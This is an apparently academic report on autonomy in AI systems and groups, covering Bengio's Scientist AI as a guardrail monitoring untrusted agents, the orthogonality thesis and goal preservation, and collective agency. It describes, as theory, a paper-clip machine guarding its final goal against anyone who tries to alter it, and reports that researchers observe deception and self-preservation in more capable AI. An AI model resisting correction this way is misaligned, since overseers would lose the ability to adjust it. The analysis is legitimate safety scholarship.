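Scientist AI's design does not remove operational autonomy. One intended use is as a guardrail that would estimate the harm another AI's proposed action might do and block the action if the risk was too high. The guardrail could run for long periods without human direction, like Feng and colleagues' hypothetical agent whose only tool is a calculator. At most, then, Scientist AI would show that a system can be intelligent without having its own goals or the power to revise them.

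### How far the proposal has come

In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bengio again proposed using non-agentic systems as a guardrail to monitor untrusted agents. His reason was that researchers observe more deception and self-preservation as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning.

A sceptic will ask whether training could produce a hidden agent by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical reply. Their Predictor, the successor to the inference machine, is "disinterested" because nothing in its training depends on the consequences of using its answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

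P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If someone generated Predictors at random, before any training, and grouped them by how well they fit the data, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

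The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. If a harmful plan needed false reassurances on 50 separate questions, and a random Predictor had an independent 50% chance of giving each one, only about one Predictor in 10¹⁵ would give them all. Bengio similarly argues in another talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors.

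This reasoning is plausible for random Predictors, but the sceptic is worried about very good ones. If good prediction required goals, the best Predictors would commonly have them, even if other Predictors rarely did. In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues answer that a perfectly trained Predictor could only give the exact Bayesian probabilities, so it could not distort its answers. Real training is imperfect, however, and they argue that R and C are small but do not measure either. The bound also concerns only danger, so it would not rule out a Predictor with harmless goals.

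The same paper lists requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable training data but gives no finished method. Scientist AI is therefore an argument that broad intelligence without goals is possible, not yet an example of it. Narrower examples do exist, such as programs that predict how proteins fold, which have advanced biology without having any aims for the world.

### Why tools tend to become agents

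People often call a system like Scientist AI a tool AI, as opposed to an agent AI. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. Agents are cheaper and faster, because nobody has to read their recommendations and carry them out. They also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

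The argument from cost is about practical pressure, and Bengio and colleagues accept much of it, saying that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems. They also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answer. One reader of Bengio's 2023 essay thought this step so small that people who had the tool would be tempted to take it. The reader compared it to human cloning, which people could probably do but have mostly avoided, although cloning is less profitable than AI and most people find it more repugnant. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the predictor could be the basis of an agent with similar guarantees. None of this suggests that the predictor is an agent before someone adds the extra parts.

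The argument from learning comes closer to the claim that intelligence needs autonomy. Choosing data well can greatly reduce how much of it a learner needs. Suppose a chemist wants to know at which of 1,024 temperature settings a compound starts to break down. She needs ten tests if she always tests the middle of the remaining range, but typically hundreds if she tests settings at random.

But the rule "test the middle" includes no goals of its own, and someone else can decide which compound to study. Bengio and colleagues plan to use a more elaborate rule of the same sort. A separate network would propose experiments, favouring those likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, and people would decide whether to perform them. Waiting for people takes time, which creates pressure to let the system run its own experiments. Doing so would give the system more operational autonomy,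 but it need not give it any new final goals.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises the theoretical objection that nobody can discover causes without either making causal assumptions or intervening in the world. Suppose records show that people who drink more coffee sleep worse. Coffee may spoil their sleep, or bad sleep may make them want coffee. The two theories can fit the records equally well, because the probability of any combination of coffee (C) and sleep (S) can be written either way:

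P(C) × P(S | C) = P(S) × P(C | S)

More records of the same kind won't help tell the theories apart. A researcher could do that by tossing a coin to decide who drinks coffee, since bad sleep can't affect the toss.

Commenters on the post reply that a system could start from reasonable assumptions, for example that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answers that a system that relied on human descriptions would be an index of existing knowledge, not a scientist. This objection has some merit, because new science often starts with what existing descriptions don't cover.

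However, the objection shows at most that somebody has to intervene, not that whoever gains the causal knowledge must be autonomous. A statistician can learn from a drug trial without meeting a patient, because other people randomized the treatments and recorded the results. Scientist AI could learn from such records too, and could propose new trials for people to carry out. Even a system that ran the trials itself would gain affordances rather than goals of its own, just as a laboratory assistant can perform experiments that someone else designed.

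### Goals that never change

A system can also have a goal and still lack rational self-government. The best-known defence of this possibility is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The "almost" is needed because some systems, such as thermostats, are too simple to represent a goal like ending poverty.

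The usual model of a rational agent makes the thesis look natural. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The probabilities come from the agent's knowledge of the world, and the utility function U assigns a value to each outcome. Greater intelligence improves the probabilities and the search for good actions, but nothing in the formula restricts U. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paper clips turns the whole universe into them. It would need an excellent knowledge of physics and engineering, which would be just as useful for a different goal, such as making staples.

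One might expect such a machine to grow out of its goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, sets out the standard reply, which he calls the finality argument and goes on to reject:

1. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. No higher goal could justify the change, because nothing ranks above a final goal.
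4. Therefore, a rational agent will not change its final goal.

Suppose the machine expects to make a billion paper clips if it keeps its goal, and none if it reprograms itself to want staples. It would make a billion staples after the change, but it has to decide beforehand, when it values only paper clips. So it keeps its goal and protects it against anyone who tries to alter it. There are exceptions, such as a trustworthy offer of two billion paper clips in return for wanting staples, but even then the machine would be changing its goal to get more paper clips.

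If this is right, great intelligence can exist without rational self-government. The machine can reflect on its methods, beliefs and programming, but it evaluates its final goal only by that same goal, so the goal always passes. It has plenty of operational autonomy. Whether it has goal autonomy depends again on what "own" means. The goal steers the machine, as Kugele and Franklin require of an agenda, but somebody else chose it.

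People sometimes change their final goals, as when a political activist gives up her cause and devotes herself to her family. According to Totschnig, defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left people with a jumble of competing impulses and no single final goal to begin with. This reply limits the argument to agents with a well-defined utility function, which a system that learned its behaviour from examples may also lack. The finality argument therefore describes a possible kind of intelligence and doesn't predict how every intelligent machine will behave, but the possibility of such an intelligence is enough to counter the claim that intelligence requires self-government.

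### Totschnig's case for revision

Totschnig objects that the finality argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. A self-driving car can keep a fixed goal because its model of the world covers only traffic. A general intelligence would keep learning, and what it learned could change how it interpreted its goal.

For instance, the paper-clip machine might consider whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. Totschnig borrows this puzzle from the philosopher Petersen. If the machine decides that the wire isn't a paper clip, it will leave much of the universe alone. More technical instructions would not entirely solve the problem. Physicists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, but the terms in that definition depend on further theories, which could turn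 out to be wrong. Chemists once thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. Nobody today could carry out an order that mentioned phlogiston without first deciding what the people who wrote the order would have wanted.

Totschnig says that this process of reinterpretation is, for all practical purposes, full autonomy. It would make the machine hard to predict. But a judge who applies an old law to a new technology may also reach a surprising result without deciding what the law should be. Similarly, a machine can question what counts as a paper clip without questioning whether to make paper clips.

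Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the individual will. On each of these views, Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

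Defenders of the finality argument can reasonably reply that if the machine gives up making paper clips because they don't serve human welfare, it must already have cared about welfare. In that case, paper clips were never its final goal, and it has only corrected a mistake about means. To answer this, Totschnig must show that the machine could discover a value it did not previously hold and be motivated by the discovery.

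People can understand a value without being motivated by it. An anthropologist can explain why a community forbids pork and then eat pork at home. Scientist AI would be an extreme case. In Bengio and colleagues' design, it would store the sentence "torture is wrong" as something a particular person said. It might accurately predict who would agree and what arguments would persuade them, but none of this would give it an aim.

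The strength of Totschnig's conclusion also varies. He sets out to show that a general AI may well change its final goal. That is plausible, especially for systems without a tidy utility function, but other intelligent systems might still never do so. Later he says we can be sure that a general AI won't pursue just any goal we give it. This would mean that any general intelligence must govern itself to some degree, but it relies on the doubtful inference that an AI that understands values will act on them.

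### From coherent reasons to ethics

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, also find the engineers' idea of autonomy too weak, but they draw a more reassuring conclusion than Totschnig does. They would call the paper-clip machine independent, not autonomous. In their view autonomy requires rationality, and rationality brings ethics with it. The argument runs:

1. Behaviour is autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
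2. Reasons can explain behaviour only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. Therefore, no autonomous action is unethical.

Premise 1 distinguishes actions from other behaviour. A hiccup has causes but no reasons. When someone holds her breath to stop the hiccups, her behaviour has causes in her brain, but her reasons also explain it. Hooker and Kim say that a neural network's output is only a cause of a robot's behaviour, as with a hiccup, and that an autonomous robot would also have to supply reasons. They admit that they do not fully argue for this theory of two kinds of explanation, and invite readers to judge it by its results.

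Premise 3 relies on the idea that the validity of a reason doesn't depend on who has it. Hooker and Kim infer that an agent's reasons must be consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. Suppose someone lies simply because deceiving people is convenient. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve its purpose. By contrast, the Amsterdam office workers who lied to the Nazi police to protect Anne Frank pass the test. Their purpose was to avoid giving the family away, and they would have achieved it even if the police expected such lies.

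Hooker and Kim also require the agent to state its real reason. For example, an ambulance might have separate instructions to use its siren for non-urgent journeys between particular addresses at particular times. Each instruction would apply so rarely that other drivers would hardly notice. But the real reason for all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren to save time, drivers would start to ignore sirens.

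This test is useful for a designer, but it has serious problems as a proof that rational machines are ethical. One is that unethical reasons often explain behaviour very well. If a dealer sells a forged painting because he needs money and thinks the buyer can't tell, those reasons explain the sale, and a court would rely on them. According to Hooker and Kim, the sale isn't an exercise of agency. They could still blame the dealer for failing to use his capacity for coherent action, but they would have to deny that we know why he sold the painting.

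The test can also condemn harmless behaviour. Someone swims at seven in the morning because the pool is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty pool came at seven, it would be full. It would be absurd to call the swim unethical or to say that she had no intelligible reason for it. She could restate her reason as wanting an empty pool and knowing that few other people get up so early. But a liar could equally say that he wants to deceive someone and knows that most people tell the truth. Hooker and Kim need a principle that allows the swimmer's qualification but rejects the liar's, and consistency alone doesn't seem to provide one.

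The paper-clip machine is an even harder case, because it can accept that every agent should turn everything into paper clips, which would produce more of them. Hooker and Kim would answer with another principle, respect for autonomy, which forbids interfering with other agents' plans. They argue that if I override your plans for some reason, I must agree that you could override mine for the same reason, so I both choose and reject my own plan.

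This is a contradiction only for an agent whose plan is unconditional. The machine's goal is more paper clips, no matter who makes them, so its plan can be "make paper clips here, unless someone else could make more". Hooker and Kim also treat plans as conditional. They allow a robot to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't seen, because she planned to cross only if no car was coming. The machine's reasons can therefore be consistent while it destroys everyone else's plans. To rule this out, one would have to add that other agents' plans matter in themselves, which is an ethical premise.

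Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to autonomous machines, not to all intelligent ones. Hooker and Kim think giving a machine the ability to produce and test its own reasons would be extremely difficult, and might be possible only in limited domains such as driving or household chores. They assume that engineers can build capable machines that lack this ability.

### What self-governing machines would need

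Wheeler's conditions for a self-governing machine make these positions easier to compare. He starts from Boden's three questions about a system's mechanisms, which concern experience, emergence from within and reflection. He treats the answers as coordinates in an "autonomy space", so a system can be far along one axis and near zero on another. Craig Reynolds's simulated birds illustrate emergence, since they form a flock without a leader while each follows three simple rules about its neighbours.

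In Wheeler's account, a fully autonomous agent needs a life-plan of its own and the ability to adopt new "pro-attitudes" in response to experience and evidence. Pro-attitudes are the values, desires and beliefs by which an agent favors some things over others.

| Condition | Scientist AI | Paper-clip machine | Totschnig's general AI | Hooker and Kim's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience shapes its mechanisms | In training only, with no memory between questions | Yes | Yes, including how it understands its goal | It must at least gather beliefs about facts |
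| Mechanisms emerge from within | Partly: it learns them, but for a fixed objective | Yes, if it redesigns itself | Probably | Left open |
| It can reflect on and change its mechanisms | No: it can examine its explanations but not redesign itself | Yes, in order to make more paper clips | Yes | It tests its plans and rejects incoherent ones |
| It has its own life-plan | No | It has a plan, for an end that others chose | Yes, once it settles on its own values | It forms plans for particular actions |
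| It can adopt new values | No | No | Yes | Not required |

A paper-clip machine that improves itself meets all three of Boden's conditions but still cannot question its purpose. Hooker and Kim's machine could reject an order to use the siren for a routine journey without ever asking why it should drive an ambulance. Only Totschnig's general AI clearly meets the condition about new values, because Totschnig assumes that understanding a value is enough to adopt it.

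Wheeler is fairly hopeful that ordinary techniques could satisfy this condition. He cites a proposal that the brain revises its pro-attitudes by Bayesian inference, which AI researchers have long used. But Scientist AI would use Bayesian inference throughout and revise only its beliefs. Observations can count against a belief, as rain does against a forecast of sunshine, but it is much less clear what would count against a desire. A programmer could supply a rule, such as weakening a desire whenever fulfilling it turns out worse than expected. The machine would then revise its desires by a standard that somebody else chose, though people also learn many of their standards from others. Such a rule might give a machine a modest form of self-government, but the machine would not need the rule to predict or plan well.

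## Arguments about whether a group can be autonomous in its own right

It is less clear that a committee, a company or a swarm could have desires and revise them than that a single machine could, because whatever a group does, its members do. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs and attitudes was only an indirect way of talking about its members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most industrial workers are. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, concedes that Quinton may be right about the working class, but argues that organised groups such as companies, courts and universities are different.

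List counts something as an intentional agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its environment to pursue those goals in light of what it represents. A company can do this through its accounts, its plans and its staff. The conditions are deliberately general. Even a thermostat can meet them, so meeting them doesn't show that a group has goals of its own, or that its beliefs are more than its members' beliefs added together. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that a group's beliefs sometimes are more than that.

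### The discursive dilemma

Suppose A, B and C, the three committee members of an allotment society, have to decide whether to buy a greenhouse. They agree that the society should buy it if and only if the society can afford it (p) and enough gardeners would use it (q). A accepts both claims, B accepts only p, and C accepts only q.

| | p: the society can afford it | q: enough gardeners would use it | p and q: the society should buy it |
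|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent, a pattern known as the discursive dilemma. To be consistent, the committee has to overrule a majority on at least one of the three questions. It could buy the greenhouse, against the wishes of B and C. It could refuse and conclude that too few gardeners would use it, against the views of A and C. Or it could refuse and conclude that it lacks the money, against the views of A and B.

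If each member were equally likely to accept both claims, only p, only q, or neither, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent. Real opinions are less random, but a committee that decides dozens of connected questions will probably meet the problem eventually. It can avoid the problem by voting only on the purchase and recording no reasons. Courts can't do this because they have to give reasons. Nor can a committee that voted on the money in March and the demand in April before reaching the purchase in May.

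Pettit's preferred solution is a premise-based procedure, in which members vote separately on p and q and the group accepts whatever follows. Under this procedure, the society buys the greenhouse, although two of its three committee members think it shouldn't. If ten members vote on ten premises and each rejects a different one, every premise passes by nine votes to one, and the group accepts a conclusion that none of its members accept. According to *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis* (Botting, 2011), List and Pettit think groups have a practical reason to accept such results, since a group that behaves irrationally will struggle to attract and keep members.

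The procedure gives the society a limited independence from its members. Suppose B came to doubt that the society had the money. B would still oppose the purchase, so the members' opinions of the purchase would not change. But p would now lose by two votes to one, and the society would not buy the greenhouse. The society's decision therefore depends on more than what its members think about the purchase. It still depends on what they think about all the relevant questions, and anyone who knew those opinions and the rule could predict it.

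Members can also vote on principles. For example, two of a charity's three trustees might hold that children should come before adults, and two might hold that people abroad should come before people at home, while only one accepts both principles and wants the charity to help children abroad. Under a premise-based procedure, which derives the purpose from the principles that win a majority, the charity adopts that purpose anyway. With a third principle, and each trustee rejecting a different one, it could adopt a purpose that no trustee wanted. This resembles goal autonomy because nobody chose the purpose, although the trustees did choose the principles and the rule that produced it. They could also abandon the rule if they disliked the results, so the charity is independent only while they keep it.

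Pettit concludes that groups that put collective rationality first deserve recognition as subjects in their own right. Botting disagrees because he thinks we can always restate a claim about such a group as a claim about its members. "The Simpsons went to church" means that each of the Simpsons went. Some restatements are more complicated, as when "The society believes it should buy the greenhouse" means that enough members accept each premise and all of them accept the rule. Botting also doubts that consistency does much to hold a group together. People tend to care more about conclusions, such as whether a criminal goes to prison, than about premises, so a group that kept reaching conclusions its members hated would probably lose members too.

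Botting is right that the society's belief involves nothing beyond the members, their opinions and the rule. But a person's beliefs presumably depend on her neurons in much the same way, and she is still an agent. Botting replies that neurons have no beliefs, whereas members do, and that agency belongs to the level at which it first appears. Oddly, this implies that a group whose members were too simple to believe anything would be a better candidate for agency than a group of intelligent members. If Botting is right, whether a swarm of AI instances could be an agent may depend on whether a single instance already is one.

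### Blame without a guilty member

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company's safety standards were very bad at every level, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap. If the company was to blame for something none of its staff were to blame for, it seems to have acted in its own right.

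List warns that the gap alone doesn't prove this. An unforeseeable movement of pedestrians can cause a stampede in which people are badly hurt though no one is to blame, and the ferry disaster might have been similar. In List's view, a group is responsible only if it can make normative judgements and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and has control over its choices. A well-organised company may meet these conditions, unlike a crowd of pedestrians.

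The philosopher David Copp argued in 2007 that a group can be blameworthy when no member is, a claim he called the collective moral autonomy thesis. In one of his cases, a gunman threatens to kill a prime minister unless she releases a dangerous prisoner. Only she has the authority to release him, so when she gives the order, the government acts. The need to save her life outweighs her obligation to keep him in prison, so all things considered, she does nothing wrong. But Copp argues that the government is to blame, because the threat is only to her and nothing outweighs the government's own obligation to keep him in prison.

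Two other philosophers, Seumas Miller and Kirk Ludwig, rejected this argument. Miller argues that the prime minister's office obliges her to refuse, but that as an individual she has an excuse for not refusing, so she is responsible for the release but not blameworthy. In his view, the government isn't morally responsible at all, because none of its other members knew about the threat or could have done anything. Ludwig thinks that anyone who takes such an office agrees to put its duties before her own life, so the prime minister is blameworthy, though there would be no point in punishing her.

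Copp replied to both critics in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012). Botting had already defended Copp's view of this case. He argues that Miller assumes what Copp denies when Miller infers that the government is innocent because its members are. He also argues that Miller's division of the prime minister's duties is confused, since an obligation that holds "all things considered" can't leave out everything outside her job. Against Ludwig, he argues that whether an office requires its holder to die for it depends on the rules of the particular government, so Ludwig can't simply stipulate that it does.

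These replies meet the objections, but the case has other weaknesses. Botting admits that the case assumes, implausibly, that an order given at gunpoint is valid under the government's own rules. If it isn't, the government never released the prisoner. The prime minister's excuse may also apply to the government. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens' lives, so saving hers is presumably a reason for the government as well as for her.

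Another of Copp's cases avoids both problems. A prison board votes down a proposal to improve security, and people are hurt in a riot that follows. One member, Carol, voted for the proposal. Bob, Ted and Alice voted against it, each for a good private reason. Copp concludes that the board is to blame but none of its four members is. Ludwig imagines a board consisting only of Ted, who has the same private reason. He says that if we excuse Ted, we can't still blame the board, because there is nobody else to blame. Botting answers that Ted's reason excuses Ted but not the board, even if he is its only member.

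It is then unclear what blaming the board would mean, because Ted would have had to do anything that the board should have done differently. One could ask the board to compensate the victims, but as Ludwig says about a different case, an organisation can owe compensation without being blameworthy.

That case applies the discursive dilemma to a university. A candidate must excel in research, teaching and service to get tenure. Each of three committee members thinks the candidate excels in two of these areas, but they disagree about which two. The committee tells him it has found him excellent in all three, then unanimously denies him tenure. Copp supposes that the people who designed the procedure couldn't reasonably have foreseen this, and concludes that the university is to blame though no person is. Ludwig replies that a group can't be expected to foresee what none of its members could.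 Botting says this begs the question, but Ludwig seems to be right, since a university can anticipate problems only through the people who work for it and the systems they set up.

Botting accepts only a weaker thesis. He argues that a group can be blameworthy for an act when no member is, but that at least one member must have had some responsibility for that act or a related one, even if other considerations outweighed that responsibility. He thinks the tenure case doesn't support even this thesis, because the committee members have no private excuses that the university lacks. The ferry disaster might be a better example, because many people could each have committed a minor, excusable lapse while the company had no excuse for tolerating all the lapses together. Groups would then have the same limited independence in matters of blame as the premise-based procedure gives them in matters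 of belief, since a group's standing can differ from every member's but still depends on what the members did.

### Groups that maintain themselves

Arguments about belief and blame usually take group membership for granted. Copp's university includes the tenure committee but not the candidate's family, and it would be useful to know why. Lewis-Martin (2022) writes in *What kinds of groups are group agents?* that philosophers have largely overlooked what makes a group a single thing, separate from its surroundings. He answers that a group agent must have what this report calls self-maintenance autonomy.

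Lewis-Martin's test is whether a group is both operationally closed and precarious. A group is operationally closed if its processes produce and sustain one another. In a university, for example, lecturers need students to teach, students need administrators to enrol them, and administrators need the fees that teaching brings in. A group is precarious if each process would stop or run down without the others, as teaching would if nobody paid the lecturers. Things outside the group can support it without belonging to it, as the sun supports a plant.

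Suppose John and Jane agree to paint their house together. Lewis-Martin says they are not a group agent, because Jane can carry on painting if John hurts himself. But suppose they start a painting business in which John finds customers and Jane paints. If either of them stops and nobody takes over, the business fails. Each now fills a position that someone else could fill, so the business could eventually continue with neither of them.

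Lewis-Martin does not require a group's members to share its goals or even know them. A machine can fill a position as well as a person can, and he allows that a group may have no human members. He also denies that an agent must have beliefs, since a plant can turn towards the light without any. These features make his test easier to apply to AI systems than tests that require members to intend something together.

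List and Pettit describe strangers on a beach who form a human chain to get a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer. They deny that the chain is a group agent, because it has no single system of beliefs and desires that would let us predict what it will do next. Lewis-Martin thinks it passes the test and is a group agent, if only for a few minutes, because the chain breaks if someone in the middle lets go.

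This seems too generous. A chain that breaks when one person lets go depends on all its members, but operational closure also requires them to sustain one another's activity. The strangers hold on mostly because they are concerned for the swimmer, who isn't part of the chain. If mutual dependence were enough, John and Jane would become a group agent whenever he held the ladder for her and stop being one when she climbed down.

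Self-maintenance also doesn't guarantee internal independence. A housing cooperative might keep itself going for decades while putting every decision to a vote of its residents, without trying to keep the decisions consistent. It would pass Lewis-Martin's test, but its opinions would always be those of the majority. By contrast, a committee of inquiry might use a premise-based procedure to reach conclusions that its members reject, but rely on a government for its staff, budget and existence.

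### Control over a group's goals

An independent group might still be unable to change its goals. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* (de Haan, 2023) argues that whether a group can have moral duties depends on its ability to change its goals for good reasons. An agent has positive control if it can form and update its goals, and act on them, in light of its moral understanding. It has negative control if no other agent can arbitrarily and decisively interfere with this.

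De Haan illustrates negative control with a man called John, whose brain contains a device that lets a neuroscientist block any change in his intentions. John intends to take a boat out, notices that it is leaking oil, and tries to change his mind, but the neuroscientist blocks the change. The oil spreads across a lake. John then sets out to rescue as many fish as he can, but finds a pump that would clean up the whole spill and decides to use it instead, and the neuroscientist lets him. De Haan argues that even when John does the right thing, whether he does it is not up to him, so it would be unfair to hold him to moral duties.

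The neuroscientist controls what John intends, whereas someone who holds a door shut only stops him from opening it. The developer of an AI system can also do more than block its actions. If a company could change the goals of every instance in a swarm at will, the swarm would have no more negative control than John, however long the company left it alone.

De Haan argues mainly against the autonomy of groups he calls purposive, which form around a goal and have no procedure for making decisions. According to an influential theory by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, people who jointly commit to doing something can cancel the commitment only if they all agree. Each member can therefore keep the group to its original goal, just as the neuroscientist keeps John to his. Dropping the unanimity requirement wouldn't help much. Suppose that 1,000 members of a mob of 1,500 decide to stop rioting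 and clean up the streets. De Haan says that the mob has then shrunk to 500 rioters with the same goal, and the other 1,000 have started a new group.

An organised group can avoid this problem. If a company's members have authorised its board to set goals, the company can change its goals even if some members object, and still be the same company. De Haan therefore concludes that organised groups can have duties but mobs can't, even if mobs are agents.

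De Haan calls the rioters' veto arbitrary because the rest of the mob never agreed to give it to them. But a walking party might agree at the start that any member can veto a change of route. That veto would not be arbitrary, so de Haan could say that the party has become an organised group. Yet it would find changing route just as hard as a party that never discussed the matter. De Haan's test seems to be partly about whether power within a group is legitimate, which is relevant to the group's duties but less relevant to whether it can govern itself.

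The human chain passes Lewis-Martin's test but fails de Haan's, because the strangers have agreed on one goal and have no agreed way to replace it. If the swimmer reached safety and someone further out began to struggle, each stranger would have to decide whether to join a new rescue. The allotment society passes de Haan's test more easily, provided that its members have given the committee authority to change its plans.

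### A honeybee colony

When a honeybee colony outgrows its nest, the old queen and thousands of workers leave and cluster on a branch. Scouts look for a new home, such as a hollow tree. A scout that finds a good site returns and performs a dance that indicates the site's direction and distance, and tends to dance longer for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves. Support for poor sites gradually declines. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, they prompt the cluster to take off, and the swarm flies there.

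Quinton's analysis doesn't fit a bee swarm choosing a nest site. "The swarm has chosen the oak" can't mean that most of the bees prefer the oak, since most of them have never seen it. Even a scout may not have compared the oak with anything else, because she can dance for the only site she has visited. The comparison happens through the dances, perhaps without any individual bee making it.

By List's three conditions, the colony is very plausibly an agent. The numbers of scouts dancing for different sites represent what the scouts have found, and the swarm acts on that information to get a home. But the discursive dilemma hardly applies, because bees don't vote on premises or notice contradictions. The colony has a view that its members lack, but it does nothing to keep its views consistent. Botting could still say that the choice is a complicated result of what individual bees do. But if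 bees have no attitudes, his own criterion gives him less reason to deny that a colony is an agent than to deny that a committee is.

Lewis-Martin thinks bees most likely form group agents, and a colony fits his test better than most human groups. The queen relies on workers to feed her, the workers rely on one another for food and warmth, and the colony would die out without the queen's eggs. Few companies have members who depend on one another this much, and no company produces its own members as a colony does.

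By De Haan's test, the colony can't have duties, because the bees have no moral understanding and so the colony lacks positive control. If we ignore morality and ask only about control, the colony does fairly well. Scouts can abandon one site for another, and no single scout can make the swarm choose her favourite. A beekeeper who shakes the cluster into a box decides where it will live but not which site the scouts prefer, much as someone holding a door shut doesn't change John's intention. But the swarm can change only its choice of site and can't consider whether to look for a home at all, just as the satellite navigation program can replace Sheffield but not Leeds.

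A colony therefore has operational autonomy and self-maintenance autonomy. It arguably has goal autonomy too, since no one gave it the goal of finding a home, unless natural selection counts as giving it that goal. It lacks rational self-government. The allotment society is almost the reverse, since it can debate its purpose and revise it for good reasons but would collapse if its members lost interest in gardening.

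### Collective autonomy in psychology

Psychologists use "collective autonomy" differently, to mean a group's freedom to determine and practise its own identity (Kachanoff, Taylor and colleagues, 2019, *The Chains on All My People Are the Chains on Me*). This is a form of external independence, and a group need not be an agent to have or lack it. A religious or sexual minority may have no committee, procedure or opinions as a body, but other people can still restrict how its members live.

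Kachanoff and colleagues tested whether such restrictions make members feel less autonomous as individuals and whether this in turn harms their well-being.

| Study | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three samples of 123, 129 and 370 | Correlations, including comparisons across cultures | People who thought others restricted their group felt less personal autonomy, which went with lower well-being |
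| 2 | 411 | Three surveys over four months | Perceived restriction went with lower personal autonomy and, in turn, lower well-being over time |
| 3 | 255 | Participants described a time when other groups had, or had not, unduly restricted their group | Those who described a restriction reported less personal autonomy and lower well-being |
| 4 | 389 | An intensive laboratory simulation in which the researchers restricted some groups | Members of restricted groups experienced less personal autonomy |

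The correlations in the first study could reflect causation in either direction, because people who already feel controlled may be quicker to notice restrictions on their group. The two experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. In Study 3, recalling an unpleasant episode might have lowered people's mood and affected their other answers, but Study 4 avoids this problem by imposing the restriction in the laboratory.

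In a later talk, *Collective Autonomy and it's Role in Collective Action for Racial Justice*, Kachanoff (2023) reported similar writing experiments with three samples of 114, 370 and 396 LGBTQ+ people. In every sample, those who wrote about restrictions on their community reported less personal autonomy than those who wrote about support for it. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the p-value doesn't show how large they were.

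Kachanoff attributes the effect to social identity. People derive part of their sense of who they are from their groups, so a threat to the group feels like a threat to them. Respondents to the questionnaire rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with statements such as "Other groups have tried to control what we should value and believe". A high score therefore shows that people feel restricted, but not necessarily that their group lacks freedom. Members of powerful groups can agree with such statements too. In a study of 245 white Americans, those who felt that others restricted their group expressed less support for anti-racism in a conversation a week later.

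These studies suggest that restricting a group tends to reduce its members' autonomy, or at least their sense of it. But a freer group doesn't necessarily have freer members. *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement* describes groups that gain power by restricting the people in them. In some microcredit schemes, groups of women are jointly liable for one another's loans. They repay at high rates partly because of shame and pressure to conform, and researchers have linked excessive pressure to stress and even suicide among borrowers with too much debt. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka addresses the same problem by distinguishing external protections from internal restrictions, a distinction Boileau discusses. A liberal can defend a minority's right to resist outside interference while denying it any right to force practices on its own members.

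A group and its members can each be autonomous or not, and all four combinations are possible. In the table below, a group is autonomous if it sets its own goals by some procedure and no outsider can override them at will. Its members are autonomous if they can choose and revise their own aims.

| | Autonomous members | Non-autonomous members |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous group** | A worker-owned bakery whose members vote on its plans and are free to leave | A self-governing sect that dictates its members' work, marriages and beliefs |
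| **Non-autonomous group** | Shoppers in a busy street, who each follow their own plans while the crowd decides nothing | A chain gang whose guards decide where it works and what each prisoner does |

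## How individual and collective autonomy could be told apart in AI systems

Asking whether a group or its members are autonomous makes sense when people can agree on who the members are, as they can with a worker-owned bakery. With AI systems, it is often unclear what counts as one member.

### Counting AI systems

The company in the opening example left a thousand instances of one model running over a weekend. The model is the set of numbers that training produced, and the instances formed one system with a shared message board. So there were a thousand AIs if we count instances, but one if we count models or systems. If the company stopped every instance, the model would still exist but the system wouldn't. If the company moved the message board and the unfinished work to a competitor's model, the system might survive without the original model.

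*The Pando Problem*, an essay named after a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah, points out that many ideas in AI safety take individuality for granted. To say that an AI is scheming or protecting its goals implies that a particular entity is doing so. With people, we rarely need to ask what that entity is, because a person's body, mind and motives stay together.

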